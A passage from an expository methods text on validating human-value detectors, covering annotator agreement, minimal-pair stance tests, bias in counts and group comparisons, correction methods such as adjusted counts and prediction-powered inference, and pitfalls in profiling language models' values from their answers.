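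The gap between 0.51 and 0.63 looks small, but the model's score is against an average of three rankings, which is easier to match than one person's. A perfect model of the annotators' shared reading would score roughly

√(3 × 0.63 / (1 + 2 × 0.63)) ≈ 0.91

This is only a rough guide for rankings this short, but the model has much more room for improvement than a comparison with 0.63 suggests.

Borenstein and colleagues also report an NDCG@1 of 0.87, which they call impressive. NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) is a measure from search engine research, and "@1" means that only the item the model ranked first counts. The score is that item's points divided by the points for the best available item. If the annotators' first, second and third choices are worth 3, 2 and 1 points, picking the second choice scores 0.67, and picking at random also averages 0.67. If they are worth 2, 1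 and 0 points, picking at random averages 0.50. With either scoring, 0.87 is clearly better than chance, but it doesn't mean that the model was right 87% of the time.

Together these results show that posts with a high probability usually express the value more than posts with a low one, which supports using the model to find relevant posts to read. They don't show that 0.5 is the right threshold. If someone halved all the model's probabilities, the rankings would stay the same, but the detector would never flag anything. A ranking also doesn't show whether the top item expresses the value at all or whether the bottom one doesn't, so the test can't measure precision or recall. The items were also far apart in probability, which makes them easier to rank than three arbitrary posts.

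The stance test used 20 items per value that the presence model had flagged with high confidence. Two annotators marked each of the 200 items as positive, negative, or neutral/unrelated. Their kappa was 0.47, and they then discussed their disagreements until every item had one label. Excluding the neutral/unrelated items, the stance model had an F1 of 0.72.

This is decent evidence that the model can usually tell support from opposition when a post clearly expresses a value and takes a side. In use, it also has to handle the kinds of posts that the test left out. Suppose 50 of the 200 items were neutral or unrelated and the model got 72% of the other 150 right. It would have to assign a side to those 50 too, so only 108 of its 200 outputs, or 54%, would be correct. Testing only confidently flagged items also makes the system look better than it is, because its real output includes every post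 with a probability above 0.5. The stance test also left out posts in which the presence model missed a value.

The test has only two answers, so every mistake reverses a post's stance. If the model reverses about 28% of supporting posts and 28% of opposing ones, a forum's measured net stance shrinks to 44% of its true size (1 − 2 × 0.28). The sample is also too small to measure accuracy on individual values precisely. At an accuracy of 72%, the margin of error is about ±6 percentage points for 200 posts and ±20 for the 20 posts on tradition, before removing neutral posts.

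Enriched sampling would have solved the problem that led Borenstein and colleagues to give up on labelled posts. They already had 20,000 items with probabilities. For each value, they could have sorted the items into bands by probability, labelled some from every band for presence and stance, and weighted the results. They would have needed many more labels, perhaps several hundred per value instead of 35, but they could then have measured precision and recall and produced a full table of stance errors.

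### Comparing the output with surveys

Borenstein and colleagues also checked their results against information from outside Reddit. This can reveal problems that comparing a detector with labels can't, since the detector might agree with annotators about each post and still provide little information about the people who wrote them.

The first check compared forums for the fifty US states. The more strongly a state's forum expressed tradition, the more conservative its residents tended to be in a Pew survey (a rank correlation of 0.55) and the more religious (0.63). With fifty states, the interval around 0.55 runs from about 0.3 to 0.7, so the relationship is real but its strength is uncertain. But the comparison used presence and not stance, so it shows only that people in conservative states discuss churches and customs more. A detector that only recognised religious vocabulary would probably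 produce a similar result.

The second check compared the detector's results with Schwartz and Cieciuch's questionnaire results. Borenstein and colleagues found enough Reddit material in the main language of 32 of the 49 countries and regions. They sampled up to 4,000 items per country, machine-translated them into English and ran the detector. The correlation with the questionnaires averaged −0.03 over the ten values, ranging from −0.31 for benevolence to 0.22 for tradition. None of the correlations can be distinguished from zero, which with 32 countries would require a correlation of about 0.35 in either direction.

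Borenstein and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of correlation with surveys: Reddit users differ from the people who answer questionnaires, and people online tend to react to things instead of describing their priorities. Both are plausible. The second fits what value detectors measure, because people in a country where complaints about crime are common may mention security more often without valuing it more. They also cite earlier research that applied word lists to tweets and found no correlation with surveys, so the problem isn't specific to their model.

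But the comparison of states worked, even though Reddit users in Alabama aren't typical Alabamians and they react to things too. The explanation could still hold if Reddit attracts similar people in every state but quite different people in different countries, because the bias would then cancel out only within the United States. The translations may also have lost cues that the detector needs, or the detector may make different errors on posts from different countries. The two checks were also unequal, since the first tested only tradition, the value with the highest correlation in the second.

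Human labels could help to decide between these explanations. People could label a few hundred posts from each of several countries in the original language. If their labels matched the surveys, the detector would be the cause of the mismatch, and otherwise it would not. Without such a test, the result supports Borenstein and colleagues' own advice not to treat values in online posts as a direct substitute for a survey.

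They also checked whether similar forums have similar values. Pairs of forums with similar descriptions, or with many members in common, had an average value similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.64 for random pairs. This is limited evidence that the detector works, because similar forums discuss similar subjects, and a detector that responded to topics rather than values would also pass.

### Pairs of sentences that differ only in stance

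In real texts, stance correlates with topic and tone. If most posts that mention church support the value and most that mention weddings do not, a detector can score well by learning the topics. Paired tests prevent this. The researcher writes two sentences that are as similar as possible except that one supports the value and the other opposes it, then checks whether the detector's output changes.

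Linguists call these minimal pairs. *Learning to Recognize Dialect Features* (2020), which uses them to train classifiers, explains that the edited sentence is informative because it shows a place where the feature could have appeared but didn't, whereas an ordinary negative example may have nothing to do with the feature. For example, a classifier learns much more about opposition to tradition from a sentence that would support tradition if one word were changed than from a bus timetable.

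A small set for tradition might look like this:

| What changes | First version | Second version | Correct stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A negation | "We should keep the harvest festival." | "We should not keep the harvest festival." | Supports, then opposes |
| A judgment | "The council was right to save the procession." | "The council was wrong to save the procession." | Supports, then opposes |
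| A quantity | "Too few couples still follow the old wedding customs." | "Too many couples still follow the old wedding customs." | Supports, then opposes |
| An attitude | "Thankfully, nobody has abolished the feast day." | "Sadly, nobody has abolished the feast day." | Supports, then opposes |
| Wording only | "We must keep the old songs alive." | "We can't let the old songs die." | Supports both times |
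| A fact only | "The parade passes the church." | "The parade does not pass the church." | Neutral both times |

The last two pairs are controls. A detector that reverses its answer whenever a text contains "not" would pass the first pair and fail these. The detector should mark tradition as present in both versions of every pair, so the set also tests presence. If the probability of tradition drops sharply when the writer opposes it, the detector is wrongly requiring approval for presence.

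A pair should count as correct only when both answers are correct. In the first four pairs, a program that always outputs "supports" gets half of the sentences right but none of the pairs. Guessing at random between support and opposition gets a quarter of the pairs right. About 100 pairs are enough to estimate a success rate of 80% to within 8 percentage points, but a separate estimate for negation requires about 100 negation pairs.

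*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of how language models represent negation, describes a careful way to build such a set. The researchers generated 350 pairs per main language and used a program to check that each negative sentence contained only the expected negation, in the right position. They removed duplicates and split the data so that no predicate appeared in more than one part. For value detectors, the same rule would keep all the sentences about "saving the procession" together, so that a model isn't trained on some of them and tested on others.

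Automatic checks can't determine whether an edit reverses the stance, so people need to read the pairs. *RuBLiMP* (2024), a set of Russian minimal pairs for testing grammar, has annotators reject a pair if it is implausible or changes more than one thing. For stance, annotators should also confirm that both versions still concern the value. For example, changing "We should keep the harvest festival" to "We should cancel the harvest festival" might not reverse the stance on the value, because the reason for cancelling could be a storm.

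A high score on pairs doesn't predict how well a detector will do on a real forum, where sentences are messier and most are about something other than the value. A low score is more conclusive, because if a detector can't distinguish "right to save the procession" from "wrong to save the procession", a good F1 on real posts probably comes from topic and tone. That F1 may not hold up on posts from a community that discusses the same customs but has the opposite opinion of them.

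## From labels to counts and group comparisons

People usually run a value detector over thousands of texts to count something, such as how often party manifestos appeal to security, and then compare that count with another. Tests on individual texts don't show whether these figures are right. A detector with a good F1 score can produce a total that is far off, and even when the total is correct, the difference it finds between two groups can be badly wrong.

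### How a total goes wrong

False alarms push a detector's total up, and missed cases push it down:

reported total = true total + false alarms − missed cases

F1 penalises both kinds of error equally, so it doesn't show which is more common. Here are three invented detectors, run on a collection in which 1,000 texts express tradition:

| Detector | Texts flagged | Flagged correctly | F1 | Error in the total |
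|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 500 | 450 | 0.60 | −50% |
| Balanced | 1,000 | 600 | 0.60 | None |
| Generous | 1,600 | 780 | 0.60 | +60% |

The balanced detector has the right total only because its 400 false alarms offset its 400 missed cases. If its developers removed 300 of the false alarms, F1 would rise to 0.71, but the total would fall to 700. Hopkins and King (2010), in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, warn that a method can classify a high percentage of documents correctly and still give hugely biased estimates of each category's share. A follow-up, *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, adds that this bias can grow even as the percentage of correct labels rises.

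### Why differences between groups shrink

The share of texts a detector flags depends on two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is another name for recall, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of texts without the value that the detector wrongly flags.

measured share = TPR × true share + FPR × (1 − true share)

Rearranging gives

measured share = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true share

If the error rates are the same in two groups, subtracting one group's measured share from the other's cancels the lone FPR:

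measured difference = (TPR − FPR) × true difference

Yeste and Rosso credit this result to Forman's *Quantifying counts and costs via classification* (2008). Since TPR − FPR is below 1 for any imperfect detector, the measured difference is too small whenever the error rates are the same in both groups.

Suppose 14% of manifesto sentences and 6% of news sentences express a value, and the detector has a TPR of 0.50 and an FPR of 0.05. It flags 0.50 × 14% + 0.05 × 86% = 11.3% of the manifesto sentences and 0.50 × 6% + 0.05 × 94% = 7.7% of the news sentences. The true difference of 8 points shrinks to (0.50 − 0.05) × 8 = 3.6 points. Detecting a difference of 3.6 points takes nearly five times as many texts as detecting one of 8.

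This is not visible in the total. If the two groups are the same size, the true overall share is 10% and the detector reports 9.5%. The detector overstates shares below about 9% and understates shares above that, so the errors largely cancel in the total but shrink the measured difference between the groups.

### Thresholds that reproduce the annotated share

In *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, Yeste and Rosso tested how well detectors count value mentions by comparing the detectors' counts with the expert labels for the 14,569 ValuesML test sentences. They treated each value in each sentence as one mention. Their main detector combined three models, and the table shows how its total depends on the threshold.

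| Threshold | Macro-F1 | Mentions found, compared with annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.284 | 39% too few |
| Tuned for macro-F1 | 0.335 | 28% too many |
| Matched to annotated prevalence | 0.336 | Within 1% |

The F1-tuned threshold inflates the count because maximizing F1 leads to a low threshold for rare values. Only 18% to 20% of the validation sentences with probabilities near the tuned threshold carried the value.

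A prevalence-matched threshold makes the detector flag each value as often as annotators did. If they marked tradition in 3% of 10,000 validation sentences, the researcher ranks those sentences by the detector's probability for tradition and sets the threshold just below the 300th sentence's probability. This method needs few labels. With 50 annotated documents, the total was typically within 4.4%.

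A detector can match the total number of true cases and still mislabel many individual texts. When it flags as many texts as there are true cases, its precision, recall and F1 are all equal. A macro-F1 of 0.336 therefore means that about a third of the positive labels are right, averaged over the nineteen values. These thresholds are good for counting, but they are no better than the F1-tuned ones for finding particular sentences to quote.

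The accurate total is also less impressive than it looks. The test documents came from the same mix of sources as the validation documents, so a researcher could have assumed, without using a detector, that each value was equally common in both sets. That assumption was off by 0.27 percentage points per value, compared with 0.21 for the detector. For single languages, where the mix differs, the detector's totals were off by 16.5% on average and by as much as 45%.

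### Adding up probabilities

A researcher can add up the classifier's probabilities instead of counting labels. Four sentences with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 count as one expected mention. This works if the probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, about 30% of the sentences with a probability of 0.3 do mention the value.

The raw probabilities in the Yeste and Rosso study were slightly too high, so their sum overcounted mentions by 14%. Platt scaling uses annotated texts to fit a curve that converts these probabilities into calibrated ones. After this correction, the total agreed with the annotators' count.

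Earlier evidence also favours calibrated averages for totals. Card and Smith (2018), in *The Importance of Calibration for Estimating Proportions from Annotations*, trained classifiers on texts from one period and estimated the share of each label in a later one. For labels that depend on readers' judgments, such as how a news article frames an issue, a classifier tuned for calibration had the lowest average error. Simply counting predicted labels did worse on average than assuming the shares had not changed since the first period.

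Averaging calibrated probabilities shrinks the differences between groups. Suppose a type of vague sentence expresses tradition 20% of the time in manifestos and 9% of the time in news, perhaps because the surrounding text in manifestos makes the appeal clear. If nine tenths of the annotated sentences of this type are from news, calibration gives them all a probability of about 10%. That is right for the corpus as a whole, but too low for manifestos and slightly too high for news.

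### Manifestos against news

According to the annotators' labels, manifestos and news differed significantly on nine of the nineteen values. Five were more common in manifestos: universalism–concern (by 10.2 percentage points), universalism–nature and societal security (6.1 each), stimulation (4.8) and power–resources (4.6). The other four were more common in news, by at most 1.8 points. The next table shows how four ways of counting changed these differences and those between the corpus's nine languages.

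| Method | A true 10-point difference between genres reads as | Clear genre differences found, out of 9 | A true 10-point difference between languages reads as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold tuned for macro-F1 | 11.7 | 8 | 6.9 |
| Prevalence-matched thresholds | 9.6 | 7 | 5.8 |
| Calibrated averages | 6.6 | 8 | 3.7 |
| Adjusted counts | 25.6 | 4 | 16.0 |

Calibrated averages showed eight of the nine clear differences, but they also showed five that were not significant in the annotators' labels. Their margins of error covered only chance variation in which documents were sampled. If a detector's mistakes bias a difference in one direction, the interval will be narrow but centered on the wrong value.

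Prevalence-matched thresholds kept the differences between genres close to their true size, although the shrinkage formula predicts much smaller ones. The formula assumes that error rates are the same across genres, but here they differed. For universalism–concern, the detector wrongly flagged 8.1% of manifesto sentences without the value, compared with 2.8% of news sentences without it. It also found 55% of the true cases in manifestos and 41% in news. Manifestos often discuss poverty and public services, so even their sentences without the value probably resemble sentences that have it.

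To see what these rates do, suppose the true shares are 14% in manifestos and 4% in news. The detector flags

- 0.55 × 14% + 0.081 × 86% ≈ 14.7% of manifesto sentences
- 0.41 × 4% + 0.028 × 96% ≈ 4.3% of news sentences

The measured difference of about 10 points is correct only because the extra false alarms in manifestos offset the shrinkage. Yeste and Rosso found the same pattern across the values: the more a value was concentrated in manifestos, the more often the detector also assigned it to manifestos by mistake. They warn that the errors may not offset each other in another corpus. If the true shares had both been 6%, the same error rates would have produced a false difference of nearly 6 points.

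Counts based on labels from Gemma 2 9B, the best of the four small language models tested, were worse. When prompted with examples, it found 61% too many mentions with a presence gate and 86% too many without one. A version fine-tuned on the training sentences found 54% too few. The prompted model with the gate also reversed the difference between manifestos and news for stimulation, assigning it to 1.7% of manifesto sentences and 4.9% of news sentences. Stronger models may count better, but researchers should still check a model's totals before using them.

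Language models can also leave gaps in the data by refusing to label some texts. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) examines models that guess people's race from their names and finds that missing labels cause selection bias, which a single correction for error rates can't remove. A model that refuses to label offensive posts could similarly undercount opposition to a value if the harshest critics also write the most offensive posts.

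The Yeste and Rosso study covers one corpus, with only 56 manifestos in the test set, and the detector was run on machine translations for eight of the nine languages. The study didn't compare one party with another or one newspaper with another. It also measured only whether values were present, so it provides no direct evidence on counts of support and opposition.

### Why adjusted counts overshoot

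The obvious remedy for shrinkage is to solve the equation for the true share, a method called the adjusted count:

true share = (measured share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example with equal error rates, this gives (11.3% − 5%) / 0.45 = 14% for manifestos and (7.7% − 5%) / 0.45 = 6% for news, which are the true rates.

On the real data, adjusted counts inflated genre differences by a factor of 2.6 to 3.9, depending on the version, and increased manifestos' lead on universalism–concern from 10.2 to 30.4 points. The method used a single pair of error rates, calculated from both genres together. With the shares assumed above and news making up 90% of the sentences, these pooled rates are about 0.45 and 0.033. The correction therefore divides a difference that was already correct by 0.45 − 0.033 ≈ 0.42, which turns 10 points into about 25.

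Measuring error rates separately for each genre removed the inflation on average, but the estimates became too noisy to detect any of the nine clear differences. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) describes versions of the adjusted count that move the threshold to make the count more stable. This reduces noise but doesn't equalize the error rates.

Card and Smith help explain why the method has done well in some experiments. In one test, they changed the balance of sentiment by removing tweets of one sentiment at random, and adjusted counts did far better than averaged probabilities. Random removal leaves the error rates unchanged, so the method's assumption was certain to hold. *Tweet Sentiment Quantification* (2020) also found adjusted methods stable when the class shares were shifted artificially. But on their data with labels from readers' judgments and no artificial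 changes, Card and Smith found that adjusted counts did worse on average than plain counts. Value labels also come from readers' judgments, and real groups of texts differ in subject and style as well as in how often they express a value.

Similar problems occur in other fields. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) tested a standard program that infers voters' race from names and addresses. The program understated gaps between racial groups, and the usual correction overstated them.

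Correcting two groups with the same error rates can reverse the comparison between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used a language model to judge whether two other models had answered exam questions correctly. The judge's TPR − FPR was similar for the two models in mathematics (0.64 and 0.67) but not in biology (0.18 and 0.53). Applying the same error rates to both in biology produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

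### Correcting each group with its own annotated texts

If people can annotate some texts from every group, there is a simpler correction that doesn't require equal error rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the detector's estimate for all the texts and add its average error on the annotated ones:

corrected share = detector's share in all texts + (annotators' share − detector's share in annotated texts)

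Suppose a detector flags 7.7% of 20,000 news sentences. In a random sample of 600 other sentences from the same newspapers, it flags 48 (8.0%), while annotators mark 38 (6.3%). The detector overcounts by 1.7 points, so the corrected share is 7.7% − 1.7% = 6.0%. The researcher repeats this for manifestos, using annotated manifesto sentences, and subtracts one corrected share from the other. The correction works whatever errors the detector makes, as long as the detector wasn't trained on the annotated sentences and they are a fair sample of the group.

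The correction removes bias but doesn't necessarily make the estimate more precise. The margins below come from applying the variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) to this example, with a true share of 6%, a TPR of 0.50 and an FPR of 0.05.

| Estimate | 95% margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Adjusted count, with error rates from the 600 sentences | ±4.4 |
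| Prediction-powered estimate | ±2.2 |
| Annotators' share of the 600, without the detector | ±1.9 |
| Prediction-powered estimate with a tuned weight | ±1.7 |

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the prediction-powered estimate always has a smaller variance than the adjusted count. But with a detector this weak, ignoring it altogether is better still. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this problem by giving the detector a weight, λ:

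corrected share = annotators' share + λ × (detector's share in all texts − detector's share in annotated texts)

A weight of 0 ignores the detector and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The program uses the weight that makes the margin smallest, and here that weight is about 0.35. Even then the gain is small, and nearly all the information comes from the 600 annotated sentences. This supports Card and Smith's advice that anyone who can sample from the whole collection should label a few hundred random documents and report the shares.

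Yeste and Rosso got larger gains by replacing yes-or-no labels with calibrated probabilities, since a probability of 0.45 carries more information than a "no". The annotators' labels differed significantly in 126 of the 684 possible comparisons between languages (nineteen values for each of 36 language pairs).

| Method | Average error over all language comparisons, in points | Clear differences found |
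|---|---|---|
| Counts with prevalence-matched thresholds | 1.29 | 49% |
| Share in each language's annotated documents, without a detector | 1.34 | 74% |
| Prediction-powered estimate from yes-or-no labels | 1.00 | 68% |
| Prediction-powered estimate from calibrated probabilities | 0.94 | 86% |

The correction also cut the average error in a language's total from 16.5% to about 4%. It did not improve the comparison of manifestos with news, where the errors already cancelled out.

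The 86% result relied on about 58 annotated documents per language. With about 22, the method found 60% of the clear differences, compared with 51% for counts. With about 6, it did worse than counts. Some of the gain may come from learning each annotation team's habits, so the result shows that the corrected detector agrees with the teams but doesn't show that it measures how the countries' politics differ.

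Researchers with few annotated documents can instead measure the shrinkage on validation data and divide by it. This brought the language differences back to 90% of their true size on average, but the average error over all comparisons rose from 1.29 to 1.54 points, because dividing by a number below 1 also magnifies noise. The shrinkage has to be measured on the same kind of comparison that it is used to correct. When Yeste and Rosso corrected genre differences with the shrinkage they measured between languages, the differences came out about 48% too large.

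### Counting support and opposition

Stance-based detectors have the same problems and can go wrong in more ways. *Stance Quantification* (Küçük, 2021) defines the task as estimating the percentages of texts that are in favour of a target, against it, or neither. The following illustration uses invented numbers.

Suppose a collection of answers all mention tradition. Of these, 20% support it, 70% are neutral (they mention it without taking a side) and 10% oppose it, so the true net stance is +0.10. The detector labels them as follows:

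| True stance | Share of answers | Labelled "supports" | Labelled "neutral" | Labelled "opposes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Neutral | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Opposes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Reported share | | 0.216 | 0.710 | 0.074 |

For example, the reported support is 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.08 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.216. The detector gets 82% of the answers right, and its estimates of all three shares are within 3 percentage points of the truth. But the net stance is 0.216 − 0.074 = +0.142, which is 42% too high, because the detector overestimates support and underestimates opposition, and subtracting one from the other adds the two errors.

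The weak recall for opposition is plausible. *Exploiting stance hierarchies for cost-sensitive stance detection of Web documents* (2020) describes a system that labelled 34% of the documents disagreeing with a claim as agreeing with it, and about a quarter as neutral.

Since the true shares add up to 1, we can replace the neutral share with 1 − support − opposition, which leaves two equations:

reported support = 0.08 + 0.62 × support + 0.12 × opposition

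reported opposition = 0.02 + 0.03 × support + 0.48 × opposition

Subtracting the second from the first gives

reported net stance = 0.06 + 0.59 × support − 0.36 × opposition

A collection of entirely neutral answers would therefore score +0.06. Under the formula, shrinkage also depends on whether groups differ in support or in opposition. If one group has 10 points more support than another and 10 points fewer neutral answers, its reported net stance is 5.9 points higher. If it instead has 10 points less opposition and 10 points more neutral answers, its reported net stance is only 3.6 points higher, although the true difference is the same. Such a detector would understate differences between groups that differ mainly in how often they criticise a value.

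The three-class version of the adjusted count solves the two equations for the true shares. Putting in the reported 0.216 and 0.074 gives

0.136 = 0.62 × support + 0.12 × opposition

0.054 = 0.03 × support + 0.48 × opposition

The only solution is 0.20 for support and 0.10 for opposition, which restores the net stance of +0.10. If *M* is the matrix of the nine error rates and *r* is the vector of reported shares, the true shares are (*M*<sup>T</sup>)<sup>−1</sup>*r*.

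This correction works perfectly because the error rates are exactly right. If they are slightly off, it can make the estimate worse. A test with 100 opposing answers measures their recall to within about 0.10. If the measured recall were 0.40 instead of the true 0.50, with the missing 0.10 labelled as support, the corrected net stance would be +0.045, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure.

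Error rates that differ between groups cause a bias that a larger test can't fix. Suppose a second collection has the same true shares as the first, but its authors express opposition more ironically. The detector labels 0.40 of their opposing answers "supports", 0.30 "neutral" and 0.30 "opposes". The second collection's reported net stance is +0.182, 4 points above the first's. Correcting both with the first collection's error rates gives +0.10 for the first and about +0.185 for the second. The correction roughly doubles the difference between them, although their true stance on tradition is the same.

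The equations can also produce impossible answers. If the detector labels 10% of a third collection "supports" and 1.5% "opposes", the corrected share of opposing answers is about −1.3%. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that corrected shares can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 or fail to add up to 1. Researchers can round a negative share up to zero, but it is better to treat it as a warning that the error rates don't fit the collection or the sample is too small. The equations also become unstable if the detector labels two classes in almost the same proportions. If the proportions were identical for supporting and opposing answers, no calculation could recover the number of each from the labels.

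The prediction-powered method corrects the detector's average score without using the matrix. The researcher scores each answer +1 for support, 0 for neutral and −1 for opposition, and averages the detector's scores across the collection. The researcher then subtracts the detector's score from the annotators' score on each annotated answer from the same collection, and adds the average of these differences to the detector's average. In the illustration, this correction is −0.042, which brings the estimate from +0.142 back to +0.10. The method requires a lot of annotation because net stance varies so much between answers. With 500 annotated answers from each of two collections, the margin of error for the difference in net stance is still about ±0.06.

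## Checking a detector before using it to evaluate language models

All of these problems apply when comparing answers from two language models. Models also hedge, refuse, repeat what the user has just told them and sometimes reply with a single word. Newspapers and forum posts contain few texts like that, so testing a detector on them gives little evidence of how well it will work on a chatbot's answers. Yeste and Rosso suggest using detectors to evaluate language models, but they limit their conclusions to the news and political texts in their benchmark.

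### From answers to a profile

To profile a model's values, researchers collect its answers to a set of questions, label the values in each whole answer or in its separate statements, and add up or average the labels. *What does ChatGPT return about human values?* (2023) used a word list to label values. Most later systems use another language model, often called a judge. Friedman, Benkler and colleagues (2024), in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations*, extract value statements from texts and test whether texts by people or models agree or conflict with those statements.

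Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, score statements rather than whole answers. One language model rewrites a text as short, self-contained statements of what its author believes or cares about. A second, a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, decides whether each statement is relevant to a value and whether it supports or opposes it, and then calculates

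score = P(supports) − P(opposes)

Ye and colleagues produced profiles for seventeen models by averaging over each model's statements, excluding those labelled neutral. A model with 5 supportive statements and 95 neutral ones can therefore get the same score as one with 100 supportive statements.

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to name the values that Claude models expressed in 308,210 real conversations. Working without a fixed list, it produced 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations) and professionalism (22.9%). These are presence labels, although the instructions ask for values the assistant promotes or demonstrates, and no label marks a value it opposes. A separate label records how the assistant treats the user's values, from strong support to strong resistance.

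The other two systems measure stance. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked how training changes a model's stance on eleven topics, such as immigration. At each stage of training, the model answered 550 questions five times each, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. In Schwartz's terms, most of these stances are attitudes to issues rather than values, but the method would work for either. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* applies a two-stage detector to advice models give users. GPT-4.1-mini identifies which of Schwartz's ten values are present, and GPT-4.1 then adds the stance.

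### What the human checks covered

| System | What it measures | Human check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Presence, then stance | 200 questionnaire items with known answers | 90.0% right on relevance, 91.5% on direction |
| Huang and colleagues | Presence | Reviewers read the output for 80 conversations | 98.8% acceptable |
| Bhatia and colleagues | Stance on topics | Two authors verified 100 labelled answers | 92% agreement |
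| *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* | Presence, then stance | Comparison with people's labels on 240 examples | Kappa about 0.62 |

The check with the lowest figure is probably the most informative. It compares the judge with people's own labels and corrects for chance agreement. In the same study, people agreed with each other more than the judge agreed with them (kappa between two people was 0.75 for presence and 0.81 for the full set of labels).

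The 98.8% is much easier to achieve because, as with ValuePrism, reviewers approved labels instead of choosing them. They thought of the values they would have named, then decided whether the output covered them and whether its reasoning was sound. They also saw only conversations that users had submitted as feedback, which may not be typical. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether reviewers agreed with one another.

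Ye and colleagues tested their classifier on questionnaire items, which are short, clear and written to express one value. Of the 200 items, 146 support their value, so a classifier that always answered "supports" would have scored 73% on direction. If every item was paired with the value it was written to measure, as the description suggests, a classifier that always answered "relevant" would have scored 100% on relevance. Scores on these items don't show how well the classifier works on a chatbot's answers.

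They also offer indirect evidence. Across the seventeen models, the average correlation between values that should go together was 0.57 when measured with their method and 0.21 when measured with questionnaires. But they suggest that the classifier learned in training how values relate. If so, some of the expected pattern may come from the detector rather than the models.

### Balanced answers

Suppose a user asks two models whether a town should keep its harvest festival. Model A replies: "Supporters say it keeps old customs alive and brings neighbours together. Critics would rather spend the money on safer roads, and think people should be free to use the day as they like. It depends on what the town cares about." Model B replies: "Yes. Old customs like this are worth the money."

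| Value | Model A, presence-only | Model A, stance of the whole answer | Model A, stance of each statement | Model B, presence-only | Model B, stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | Yes | Neutral | Supports | Yes | Supports |
| Benevolence | Yes | Neutral | Supports | No | None |
| Security | Yes | Neutral | Supports | No | None |
| Self-direction | Yes | Neutral | Supports | No | None |

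The presence-only detector credits model A with all four values, although the model's answer endorses none of them. If both models answered a hundred such questions in the same style, they would look equally traditional, and model A would also look kinder, more concerned with safety and more supportive of freedom than the other model.

Splitting the answer can cause the same mistake in a stance-based detector. For example, removing "supporters say" from "Supporters say the festival keeps old customs alive" leaves a statement that supports tradition. Ye and colleagues require each statement to describe the author accurately, which should exclude reported views, and annotators judged that the extracted statements met the study's criteria in over 85% of cases. However, the blog posts in the study rarely dealt with controversial subjects, where a chatbot is most likely to give both sides.

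Cutting answers short is another risk. Bhatia and colleagues limited answers to 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words. A longer answer that puts the case for immigration first could be cut off before the case against it and look supportive.

A method with an open-ended list of values can label balance itself. Huang and colleagues analysed a sample conversation in which a user demands proof that currency trading violates Islamic law, and the assistant sets out both scholarly positions. Their method extracted epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality and deference to expertise. That is a fair description of the assistant's behaviour, but Schwartz's list has no value called neutrality, so a detector built on it would have to choose among the values the answer discusses.

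### Refusals

The Bhatia study instructed GPT-4o to count answers that avoid taking a stance as "neutral", so refusals and balanced answers get the same label. The researchers examined 500 neutral examples from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5 that they used as training data, and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced. In one of the study's main results, a small Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 after training on WildChat. The label doesn't show whether the model learned to weigh both sides or to decline the question.

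Huang and colleagues do the opposite and count any refusal as strong resistance to the user's values, so "I can't help with that" is neutral in one system and strong resistance in the other. A presence-only detector may ignore that sentence, but if the model adds that the request could hurt someone, the detector will probably report security or benevolence. A model that refuses more often would then appear to care more about safety.

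Refusals may also explain some of a detector's apparent successes. Ye and colleagues used their value profiles to predict which models score higher on a safety benchmark, and were right 85.6% of the time, compared with 56.7% for questionnaires. They made those profiles from answers to prompts from the same safety project. A program that only counted refusals might also have predicted the scores well, and would be a useful baseline. Giving refusals their own label avoids all of these problems.

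### Values that come from the user

Models often repeat the values in a prompt. Huang and colleagues found professionalism in 22.9% of Claude's conversations overall, but in 69.1% of those where the user had expressed it. When Claude supported a user's values, it expressed one of the same values about 20% of the time, compared with 1.2% when it strongly resisted them. A profile of a model's values built from real conversations therefore partly reflects the users' values.

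A model's value profile also partly reflects the tasks people use it for. Claude 3 Opus strongly resisted users' values in 9.5% of conversations and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 3.0%, which makes Opus look three times as resistant. But Opus resisted less often than a sample that was mostly 3.5 Sonnet in both creative writing (7.9% against 9.4%) and software development (0.0% against 0.7%). The overall difference must come from other tasks or from how often people used each model for each task. Giving every model the same prompts removes this problem.

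Echo remains a problem because models may differ in how readily they repeat a prompt. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* uses scenarios that don't mention values explicitly for this reason, but its instructions to the models define the values, which may reintroduce that vocabulary. A simple check is to ask each question in three versions, one that praises the value, one that criticises it and one that does neither. If a model's measured stance follows the user's, the profile should report all three results rather than their average.

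It is harder to tell whether a model holds the values in a text when a user requested that text. A prayer written for a user expresses devotion, but the model probably does not. Reviewers in the Huang study found this distinction especially difficult to make with real-world material such as marketing copy. The label for strong support was also applied too often when Claude wrote persuasive text on request. Researchers should decide in advance whether to count requested text and, if they do, score it separately.

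### Very short replies

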